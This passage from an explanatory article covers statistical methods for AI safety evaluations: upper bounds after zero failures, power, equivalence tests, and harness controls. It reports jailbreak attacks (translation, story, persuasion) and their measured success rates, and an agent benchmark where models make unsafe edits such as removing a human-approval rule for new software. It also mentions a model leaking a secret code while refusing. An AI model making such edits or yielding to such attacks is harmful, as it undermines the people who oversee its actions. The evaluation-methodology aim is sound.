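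The approximation also fails for a single model near zero, where it gives B's clean result a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve, contain the true rate. It simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

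That average understates the problem for safety tests, because most of the simulated scores were far from zero. A model with a true failure rate of 1% will record no failures on 100 prompts 37% of the time, and whenever it does, the interval misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which still works well when the failure rate is near zero, or a Bayesian interval. For B, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Their Bayesian method can also estimate the probability that one model is better than another. If we assume before testing that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each model, 4 failures against 0 give a 97% probability that A's true failure rate is higher than B's. This is just below the 97.5% needed for a 95% interval for the difference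 to exclude zero.

A probability of 97% sounds much stronger than a *p*-value of 0.12, partly because the two numbers measure different things. The 97% depends on a flat prior, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the contrast agent and gives no weight to the possibility that the models are exactly equal. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test amounts to a Bayesian calculation with very conservative priors. The result can fairly be read as some evidence that B is better, but it is too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard, and the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

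Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends the bell-curve formulas that Bowyer and colleagues criticize. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formulas work with thousands. Neither paper focuses on rare failures, where the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. A test with 2,100 prompts is large by Bowyer and colleagues' standard, but if it finds only three failures, the laboratory should still use exact methods.

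### What the public suites can detect

Kaur calculated the power of eight public suites to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. For each suite she simulated 8,000 comparisons and counted how often the difference was significant.

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts per model. These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and so has a lower threshold, 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per model, and its power with AdvBench would be about 15%.

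Kaur took only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates. Two of the suites in the table don't measure harmful answers to attacks, since XSTest measures unnecessary refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The table therefore shows what a test of a given size could detect, not how the suites rank. The suites are better at detecting changes in common failures, and half of the eight have adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

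Kaur's simulation treats the two models' results as independent, so it leaves out any benefit from pairing. The benefit is greatest if B fails only on prompts that A also fails. The disagreement rate is then 0.5%, and a two-sided test needs about 1,600 shared prompts instead of 4,670 per model. AdvBench is still too small. Its 520 prompts would produce between two and three disagreements on average, while the exact test needs at least six, so it would detect the difference only about 5% of the time. This is lower than Kaur's power figure for AdvBench because her simulation used the normal approximation and a one-sided threshold.

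Miller reaches a similar conclusion about test size from a different case, a 3-point difference between two models on a test with graded scores. Miller calculates that detecting this difference requires 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of one half. Under those assumptions the variance of the difference is 1/12, but the paper mistakenly uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. A minimum of 1,000 is still reasonable for a 3-point difference, but it is much too low for detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

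Miller's formula also separates two sources of noise: the choice of questions and the randomness in each answer. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces only the second. In a hypothetical test with 198 questions, this lowers the MDE by a little over 40%. Beyond a certain point, more answers hardly help, because the noise from the choice of questions remains.

### Gaps that a leaderboard cannot resolve

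A reader of a published comparison can calculate how many questions a test would need to detect a gap as large as the one reported. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) divides the actual number of questions by this required number and calls the result the *resolution ratio*, *q*. If *q* is at least 1, the test had enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. If *q* is below 1, the gap is *unresolved*.

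For 4 failures against 0, the required number is about 188 prompts, so *q* is 0.53. (The figure is slightly below 196 because Kotawala keeps the δ² term.) A result exactly at the significance threshold has a *q* of about 0.49, so resolution is a much stricter standard than significance. If the true gap equals the threshold, an identical test on new questions will give a significant result only half the time.

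Kotawala applied the ratio to two public leaderboards of AI ability. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. One of those four had a *p*-value of 0.008, so an unresolved gap doesn't mean the models are tied.

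On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with 10,042 questions, Google's gemma-7b had a borderline lead of 0.46 points over Meta's Llama-3-8B. Only gemma-7b was right on 295 questions, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. The large-sample test gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, so the choice of test determined whether the leaderboard gap was significant at the 0.05 level. With either test, *q* was about 0.5.

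For a single comparison, as Kotawala acknowledges, *q* adds no information to the *p*-value. It is the squared test statistic divided by 2.80². But *q* lets a reader see how far the test fell short of the required number of questions, and adjust that number for correlated questions or multiple comparisons.

Kotawala also warns against planning a paired test by taking the sample size from a calculator for independent groups and multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that a textbook formula and two programs, G*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 per group, which the adjustment reduces to 515, about half the correct number. The result is too small because the calculation includes the variance of only one model, while the difference between two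 models includes the variance of both.

The general warning is right, but the account of the programs is doubtful. For independent groups, the formula above gives about 1,470 questions per group, not 736, and Kotawala found that another program, statsmodels, returns 1,471. A figure of 736 would be too small even before adjusting for pairing. Researchers should therefore check which convention their calculator follows. Kotawala doesn't claim that published work on language models contains the mistake.

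On the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the typical paired test needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller had already recommended paired tests, and Miller's sample-size formula is explicitly for them.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request. The standard correction is the *design effect*:

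design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is now the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information. The MDE grows with the square root of the design effect. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then have an effective sample size of about 150.

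The same correction applies to repeated answers, such as the five that Anthropic sampled for each of the 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. The effective sample size would be 1,640 if the five responses to a prompt were independent, and 328 if they were always the same. A correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of 3 and an effective sample size of about 550. Anthropic didn't publish the correlation, and nobody outside the company can calculate it. It probably lies between independence and complete agreement, because the card mentions one flagged prompt for which about half the responses were bad.

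*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems written from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten problems each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

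The correlation within templates was high, about 0.74. In one of Qiu's tests, which grouped programming tasks by software project, it was only about 0.04, but forty tasks from two projects still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found that correcting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10% on another. Tripling the standard error is like losing about eight-ninths of the questions. None of these tests measures safety, so a safety suite needs its own estimate of ρ.

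A comparison between two models depends on the correlation in their score differences within a group of questions. If both models do badly on the same template, the effect cancels out, but it remains if only one does. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that this correlation was usually tiny, with a median of 0.001 across the nine pairs when questions were grouped by subject. But each of the 14 subjects had about 860 questions, and in groups that large even a small correlation can greatly increase the number of questions needed. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, a correlation of 0.036 raised that number from 433 to 13,621. Correcting for the correlation increased the number of unresolved gaps from four to six.

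The answer depends on how the analyst forms the groups. Grouping by difficulty left all nine gaps unresolved, while random groups, which should have no effect, left the count at four. The formula also works poorly with very few groups, because they provide little data for estimating the correlation. Qiu avoids this problem by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other templates. A laboratory could do the same with results from earlier models if it had kept the score for each prompt.

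Kaur also warns about combining this correction with exact methods, because the effective sample size is an approximation based on variance, while an exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends publishing the ordinary exact interval next to one from a model that includes the correlation directly.

### Many comparisons at once

Laboratories usually make more than one comparison. If a laboratory tests ten categories of harm at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, it has up to a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference by chance. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten *p*-values has to be below 0.005. The exact test then requires nine disagreements in the same direction instead of six. With 100 prompts per category, this lowers the power to detect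 the removal of a 4% failure rate from 21% to about 2%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on 250 trials each and reports that 14 of the 21 pairs differed significantly. It did not correct for multiple comparisons because the evaluation was exploratory. If all seven models had been equally vulnerable, about one of the 21 pairs would have reached significance by chance, so most of the 14 differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones would survive a correction.

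Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes differences harder to detect in larger tests. For the 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the required number of questions and raised the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14. Kotawala found a similar doubling for tests that remain valid however often somebody checks the results. Such tests matter for leaderboards that add models continually and for laboratories that keep adding prompts until a difference becomes significant.

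If the laboratory is looking for ways in which B is worse than A, a strict correction to prevent false discoveries also makes it easier to report that there were none. A missed regression may do more harm than a false alarm that somebody has to investigate. The laboratory should therefore also publish the uncorrected results and say in advance which comparisons it will use to decide on release.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equally safe"

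Suppose the laboratory compresses B to make it cheaper to run, tests both versions, and finds no significant difference. It can't conclude from this that compression did no damage, because a test with only five prompts would almost never find one either. The protocol behind *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rules out this inference in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

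An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the laboratory sets a *margin*, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the models and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. The standard version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, uses a 90% interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter. If only deterioration matters, the laboratory can run a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only one end of the interval.

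*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used this method to study whether safety scores change when a model works inside a *scaffold*, a program that organises the model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. The margin was 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that the researchers thought could affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within this margin. One scaffold, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect that was also equivalent to zero within the margin, so the study was large enough to detect an effect too small to matter. On a test of social bias, ReAct's effect was −0.21 points, with an interval from −0.72 to +0.31. The other two scaffolds lowered scores on the same test by about 8 points.

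To apply the method to A and B, we can construct a 95% interval for the difference from the two models' Wilson intervals. It runs from B being 0.4 points worse to B being 9.8 points better. This range includes differences both smaller and larger than 2 points, so it doesn't establish whether the models are equivalent within that margin. If the laboratory had declared a non-inferiority margin of 1 point before the test, it could now claim that B is no more than 1 point worse than A. The data don't show an improvement, but they are fairly good evidence against a serious deterioration. The non-inferiority claim is only relative to A, whose own failure rate could be almost 10%.

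Demonstrating equivalence usually takes more prompts than people expect. If two models are equally safe and disagree on 4% of prompts, a laboratory needs about 860 shared prompts for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 percentage points. That margin is also too wide for rare harms, since it would allow a failure rate to rise from 0.5% to 2.4%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* acknowledges that a fixed margin means different things at different starting rates, although it was discussing much higher rates.

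Meeting a margin chosen after seeing the data is not evidence of equivalence, because some margin will always be wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that each of its null results would have met, but treats these margins only as limits on the size of the effect. In one replication with 33 cases, the limit was 0.43 standard deviations in either direction, which is wide enough to include an effect that would matter, so the paper classes the result as inconclusive.

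### Power calculated after the test

Kotawala cites a well-known 2001 critique, by the statisticians Hoenig and Heisey, of using the observed difference to calculate a test's power after a non-significant result. For example, the laboratory observed a fall from 4% to 0%, which a test with 100 prompts has 21% power to detect. From that low power, it might conclude that the improvement is probably real and that the test was just too small.

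The reasoning is circular because power calculated in this way is another form of the *p*-value. A result with a *p*-value of 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and higher *p*-values give lower observed power. Every non-significant result will therefore appear to come from a weak test, even if the test was very large and the models are equally good.

The observed difference is also a poor estimate of the true one, especially in a small test. A's 4 failures are compatible with a true rate from 1.1% to 9.9%. If B never fails, the power to detect the improvement is about 0.1% at the lower end and 94% at the upper end. The 21% figure is useful only as the chance that this test would detect a drop in the failure rate from an assumed 4% to zero, which doesn't depend on the observed result. The resolution ratio also uses the observed gap, so it too can help choose the size of the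 next test but isn't evidence that the gap is real.

The laboratory can avoid the problem by choosing the difference it cares about before seeing the results. For 80% power to detect a fall from 4% to 2%, it needs about 1,140 prompts per model if the two models' failures are unrelated, and about 390 shared prompts if B fails only where A also fails.

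## How can one tell that the test setup would have registered a failure?

The calculations so far assume that the recorded number of failures is the true number. But model B's zero could also come from a harness that cannot record failures. Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a broken harness will return zero whether it runs 100 prompts or 10,000. The laboratory has to test the harness itself, and it can borrow the method from biology and medicine.

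### Controls in laboratories and drug trials

A laboratory that tests patients' samples for a virus adds two control samples to each batch. The positive control contains genetic material from the virus, and the negative control is usually pure water. If the test finds no virus in the positive control, the technicians discard the results for the whole batch, including the negatives, because a chemical may have spoiled or somebody may have skipped a step. If the test finds virus in the water, something has probably contaminated the batch, and the technicians can't trust its positives.

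Drug trials have a related problem when they find no difference between two drugs. Suppose a new antidepressant does as well as an established one. Both may have worked, or neither may have worked in this trial, perhaps because patients didn't take their pills or doctors rated symptoms inconsistently. Even effective antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo in trials. The guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as ICH E10, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The most direct way to check for it is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect, and the similarity between the two drugs is evidence that the new one works too.

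The equivalent for model B is to run a model with known failures through the same harness at the same time. Model A can partly fill this role. The harness recorded 4 failures for A, so it could register at least some failures of the kind that A produces. But if the laboratory tested A months earlier, a later change to the harness could have stopped it from registering those failures, so the laboratory should run A again alongside B.

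Careless work tends to hide differences, so a company that hopes to show its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to be careful. A laboratory that hopes to record zero failures has much less reason to look for mistakes in its own test harness.

### What an imperfect harness does to the upper bound

Let *s* be the harness sensitivity, the probability that the harness records a failure when one occurs, and let *p* be the model's true failure rate. Ignoring false alarms for now, a prompt produces a recorded failure only if the model fails and the harness registers it, which has probability *sp*. Zero recorded failures in *n* prompts therefore put an upper bound on *sp*:

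*sp* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Dividing by *s* gives the bound on the true failure rate:

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

Let *p* be the model's true failure rate and *s* the share of failures that the harness detects. When no failures are recorded, the ordinary rule of three gives the upper bound on *p* if the harness detects every failure, and the bound doubles if it detects only half. Without some evidence about *s*, zero recorded failures puts no upper limit on *p*, because *s* could be zero and the harness would then record no failures even for a model that fails on every prompt.

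To get that evidence, the laboratory runs *k* positive controls, which are cases that contain the failure, and counts how many the harness catches. It should then use the lower confidence bound on *s*, because with few controls, the harness could score well by luck. If the harness catches all *k*, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/*k*), the sensitivity at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time. The table applies this to B's 100 prompts.

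| Positive controls caught | Lower bound on *s* | Upper bound on B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No controls run | 0% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 22% | 13.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 5.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 4.0% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 4.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 3.1% |

Even a few controls are very useful. Ten successful controls lower the upper bound from 100% to 4.0%, and another 49 lower it by less than a percentage point. If the harness catches only 5 of 10, the upper bound is 5.9% at the observed sensitivity of 50%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 22%, which would raise the bound to 13%. The laboratory should find out why the harness missed the other five before it reports anything.

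The controls, like the prompts, have to be independent. Twenty saved answers to one request may provide little more evidence than one. If the laboratory spreads 20 controls over ten kinds of harm, it has two for each, so a perfect score shows only that the sensitivity to any one kind is at least 22%.

Combining the two bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To guarantee 95%, the laboratory can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. Catching 20 of 20 controls then gives a sensitivity of at least 83% and an upper bound of 4.4% for B, while catching 5 of 10 gives an upper bound of 19%.

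This guarantee is often conservative. If B's true failure rate were 3.4%, the chance of catching all 20 controls and recording no failures from B would be at most about 3%, whatever the harness's sensitivity. Lower sensitivity makes the harness more likely to miss B's failures but less likely to catch every control.

False alarms don't undermine a bound based on zero failures, because they can only add to the count. Nguyen and colleagues give the general formula, in which *f* is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the harness records a failure when none occurred:

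recorded rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

False alarms matter more for model A. If *f* is 2%, a perfectly safe model would have a 14% chance of recording at least four failures in 100 prompts. A laboratory that knows both error rates can solve the formula for *p*, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With *s* at 86% and *f* at 2%, A's recorded rate of 4% implies a true rate of about 2.4%. But it would be simpler to read A's four failures and check whether they are real. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the passes.

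A comparison between models can go wrong if the harness detects one model's failures more reliably than the other's. Suppose A and B both fail on 4% of prompts, but the harness registers all of A's failures and only a quarter of B's because B phrases its answers differently. There would then be a 37% chance that the harness registers no failures for B in 100 prompts.

Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare to detect in the number of trials a laboratory can run, more sensitive detection is the only remedy within a fixed set of prompts. Lower sensitivity increases the number of prompts needed. At a failure rate of 1%, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts with a harness that detects every failure and 598 with one that detects half of them.

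A failure can be lost at any stage between the model and the score, and the losses compound. If three stages each preserve 90% of failures, the whole harness preserves only 73%. A good result from one stage therefore doesn't show that the whole harness is sensitive, although a bad result would show that it isn't. The laboratory needs at least one control that goes through every stage, plus separate controls to locate faults.

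### Lost calls and lost text

A test can go wrong before the model receives the request. Erdem (*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, 2026) studied how consistently four models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, running each model 100 times. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then audited the full logs and found that all 91 recorded refusals were messages saying that Anthropic's servers were overloaded.

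Of 1,135 calls, 91 failed without the model making a decision. The harness recorded each of these as a refusal because it retried only one other type of error. From the third step of a run onwards, a recorded refusal also ended the run, so the errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

The evidence for the correction is strong. All 91 entries contained the same error message. The errors came back in about half a second on average, while real answers took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds. In one run, Claude had already cooperated for four steps under the same instructions when the error appeared. The overload also explains why Claude's success rate on one of the tasks fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, which could have been mistaken for a change in behaviour.

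The case doesn't show that Claude never refuses such work, because the instructions described the task as authorised, the harness repeated this if it recorded a refusal in the first two steps, and Erdem tried no other description. It also doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere. But the same mistake in a safety benchmark would make a model look safer, because every server error would count as a pass.

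The basic safeguard is to record failed calls separately and leave them out of the total. If 8 of B's 100 calls had failed, its result would be 0 out of 92, and the upper bound would rise only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The loss is more serious if the errors aren't random, because if long prompts tend to time out, for example, the test may lose a whole class of attacks.

The laboratory can also scatter harmless questions with known answers throughout the run and investigate whenever an expected answer is missing. A single check at the start might have missed Erdem's problem, because the errors came in clusters and became more common through the night.

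Some mistakes leave the answers looking normal. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the harness sent Claude's requests without a temperature, so they ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0, which makes the output more random. A control that checks only whether the model answers wouldn't catch this, so the laboratory has to log the full settings of every call and compare them with the plan.

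The next component is the *parser*, the code that picks out the relevant part of the reply. It may discard the harmful part of a long answer, or fail on a format that an earlier model never used. A suitable positive control is to run the parser on saved raw replies, including some with harmful material at the very end, and check that all of that material reaches the judge. The parser can also mislabel what it finds. Erdem's parser would have labelled a refusal written in ordinary prose "unknown", so Erdem searched Claude's logs by hand for common refusal phrases and found none.

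If the laboratory keeps the raw replies, it can fix a faulty parser or judge and rescore the replies. It can't recover an answer that the server never sent or that a length limit cut off. Kaur uses a result from information theory to show more generally that rescoring can't add evidence that the original results don't contain.

### Agents that do nothing

Faulty tools can make an AI agent look safe by preventing it from carrying out harmful actions. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants. Each scenario gives the agent a folder of files and a series of ordinary requests, and most eventually include a request for an unsafe change, such as removing a rule that a person must approve new software. The judge then inspects only the file, not what the agent said, so an agent that can't edit files can't fail the test.

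The researchers ran four of the models in their own simple harness and again in other agent programs. They also measured how often each agent changed a file when the request was harmless.

| Model | Harness | ASR | Harmless requests that led to a file change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Researchers' own | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Researchers' own | 20.5% | 65.0% |
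| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 70.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | Researchers' own | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 91.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenClaw | 23.4% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Researchers' own | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Hermes | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 92.3% |

After GPT-5.3 Codex was moved into the Codex program, its attack success rate (ASR) fell by a factor of 6, but its harmless file changes fell by a factor of 14. The agent had almost stopped changing files, even when asked to make a harmless edit. The lower ASR therefore isn't evidence that the agent became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

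Bisconti and colleagues don't identify the cause of this pattern, though the Codex program can restrict an agent's permission to edit files, which would explain it. In the other five comparisons, ASR changed little, from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.8 points, so outside programs don't generally suppress failures. And 3.8% could be the right figure for a company that uses this exact combination of model and program, though its fairly safe assistant would do almost no work.

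Bisconti and colleagues combine the two kinds of result in a *Safe Agency Score*. They subtract the rate of unsafe changes from the rate of harmless ones, set negative results to zero, and multiply by the share of harmless tasks the agent completed correctly. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 68.5% to 0.6% on this score. Gemini scored 0.0% in the researchers' own harness for the opposite reason, because it made nearly every change requested, safe or unsafe. The separate rates are more informative than the combined score, since an agent that does nothing and one that does everything both score near zero.

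Harmless tasks show whether the agent can act. To check whether the harness would detect an unsafe act, the laboratory can plant a failure. It replaces the model with a short script that uses the same tools to make a forbidden change, such as switching off the approval rule, and the harness should record a failure. The script can then make a harmless edit to the same file, which the harness should not record as a failure. Because the script always acts, any error must come from the tools or the scoring. The laboratory should plant several versions of each failure, because a scorer that detects a change from "true" to "false" in the rule may not detect the deletion of the whole line.

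### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack scored 96.0% under the phrase rule, 2.7% under the language-model judge, and 62.7% under their third judge, a classifier trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the attack that hid the request in a fictional story, the classifier marked 0 of 150 cases as successes, and the language-model judge marked 56.

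A laboratory that used only the classifier could have reported, with 95% confidence, that the story attack worked less than 2.0% of the time. If the language-model judge was right about its 56 cases, the classifier missed all of them, so its sensitivity to this type of answer would be 5% or less. If the classifier was right, the judge wrongly flagged 37% of the answers. Their definitions of success may also have differed.

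The disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody had validated the language-model judge for this task, and the individual answers had no independent labels. The story attack produced only one answer per request, so the judges choosing different answers can't explain the disagreement, though it could for some of the other attacks.

The classifier recorded a 60% success rate for one of the other attacks, so it wasn't simply broken, but the results contain no example of it recognising a successful answer written as a story. A positive control should therefore resemble the answers the judge will score. If the classifier did miss the 56, testing it on plainly written harmful answers would probably have made it look more reliable than it was on stories.

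More is known about the translation attack, because the researchers read Vicuna's final answers and found that most only translated the request. This is good evidence that the phrase rule counted failed attacks as successes. It doesn't give an exact error rate, because the attack produced up to four answers per request and the phrase rule counted a success if any of them passed, while the researchers read only the one that a separate program had selected.

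Laboratories can settle such disagreements by having people label saved responses without knowing which model or attack produced them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend including both the responses on which judges disagree and a representative sample of the whole set. The labels have to be compared response by response, because two judges can each find ten failures in the same 100 responses without agreeing on any of them. The judge should also rescore the responses after harmless formatting changes, to test whether its decisions are stable.

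It also matters whether the judge took part in the attack. In this study, the language model used as the judge also wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack. Against Vicuna, this attack scored 100% under that judge and 18% under the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the judge's dual role caused the gap, but they recommend a separate judge for the final score, because an attack guided by a judge may learn to score well with that judge without eliciting any useful harmful content.

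With only 100 prompts, the laboratory could more simply read all of B's responses, and the result would then depend on the reader's accuracy instead of the judge's. In a suite of 2,100 prompts, the laboratory could read a random 100 of the responses that passed. If none contained a failure, the rate of missed failures would be below about 3%, which is no better than the bound from reading every response in a 100-prompt test. An automated judge therefore adds little evidence of safety until someone has measured its sensitivity.

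The laboratory can also reuse A's four failed responses as positive controls. If the harness catches them again, it probably still works as it did when the laboratory tested A. But the harness has already caught these four, so they can't reveal a type of failure that it has always missed.

### High agreement, low sensitivity

Developers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with a person, which can be misleading when failures are rare because a judge that passes everything will agree most of the time. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) tested whether judges could assess responses to tricky instructions, such as a command that appears inside a quoted document. Three small models responded to 18 items each, and Reynolds labelled the 54 responses. Seven broke the stated policy. Reynolds also labelled whether the model had completed its task,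 and 11 responses were partial successes.

The first judge agreed with Reynolds on 88.9% of the policy labels, but a judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored 85.2%. The first judge found only 3 of the 7 violations. It recognized none of the 11 partial successes and labeled 10 of them as full successes.

This judge was one of the three models under test, and it was given a description of the correct behaviour for each item. Reynolds therefore ran three judges, each with and without that description. The six versions identified 0, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0 of the partial successes, and between 3 and 6 of the 7 policy violations. The judge with the highest agreement on task success never used the "partial" label when it had the description, so it scored well without making a distinction it was supposed to make.

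For safety, the policy violations matter more than the partial successes, which were mostly cases of unfinished work. If the seven violations were independent and the judge caught 3, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 13%; if it caught 6, the bound would be 48%. Those figures would raise the upper bound on model B's failure rate in its clean test to 23% and 6.2%. The real uncertainty is greater, because three of the seven violations came from the same item.

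The highest-scoring judge fell from 6 out of 7 to 3 when it no longer had the description of the correct behaviour. This suggests that a test that supplies the description may exaggerate how well a judge will do without it. But Reynolds found that the average effect across the three judges was small and could have been due to chance.

The reference labels are also open to doubt. Reynolds wrote the items and labeled all the responses alone, so a disagreement could be the judge's mistake or Reynolds's. In one item, "the previous instruction" could refer to either of two instructions, the models chose different ones, and Reynolds now questions the original label. In another, a model refused to reveal a secret code but repeated it while explaining the refusal. This response would pass if the judge checked for refusals but fail if it checked for leaks. The laboratory has to decide whether a failure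 means a missing refusal or a leak before it can choose its controls.

A simple set of rules flagged all seven policy violations for review, so on this narrow task it did better than any of the language models. It also gave low priority to 8 of the 18 responses that fell short of full success. Checks for exact words work well when the forbidden output has a known form, but they are less useful when the answer needs interpretation.

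Giving the judge better instructions may not be enough. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges new definitions of safety. Faithfully applying the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of the decisions, but the judges changed only about 5%. A laboratory should therefore rerun its controls after rewriting a judge's instructions.

### Errors in the final count

The scoring program can also hide failures, depending on how it treats unclear cases. Bisconti and colleagues sort results into unsafe, blocked and uncertain, and their attack success rate (ASR) counts only unsafe results as successful attacks. They call this conservative, which is true when the aim is to show that models are vulnerable, but the cautious choice for showing that a model is safe is to count uncertain cases as failures.

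Which model looks safest depends on how one counts the uncertain results, those the judge couldn't classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ASR in the study, with 32 unsafe results out of 156 (20.5%), but another 35 were uncertain. Counting those as unsafe would raise its rate to 43%. GPT-5.3 Codex would rise only from 23.1% to 30.8% and would become the safest of the nine models. Mistral's Devstral 2512 would go from 50.6% to 93%. These are upper limits, since some of the uncertain cases were probably safe.

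False alarms can also add up when one success in many attempts is enough to count a request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, then 50 attempts per request will produce a false success on 39.5% of requests. The laboratory should therefore run its negative controls with the same number of attempts per request as the real test.

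The laboratory can check the counting program by giving it an invented results file with a known answer. For a file of 100 prompts with 3 failures, 5 server errors and 2 uncertain cases, the program should report 3 failures among 95 completed tests and list the 2 uncertain cases separately.

### Testing the whole harness

A control for the whole harness needs a model that readily produces the forbidden behaviour, such as an open model that never had safety training or has had it removed. The laboratory gives this model the same 100 prompts and settings as B, and a person confirms which answers are harmful. If the model complies with all 100 requests and the harness records 97 failures, the sensitivity is at least 92%, and the upper bound on B's failure rate is 3.2%.

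Nguyen and colleagues' results include an accidental and weaker version of this control. On the 50 unmodified requests where Llama 2 had no failures, the phrase rule counted 15 failures for Vicuna, the language-model judge counted 12, and the classifier counted 2. The first two judges could clearly detect failures on unmodified requests, so Llama 2's zeros under them are more informative than its zero under the classifier. This isn't a proper positive control, because nobody checked how many of Vicuna's answers were really harmful.

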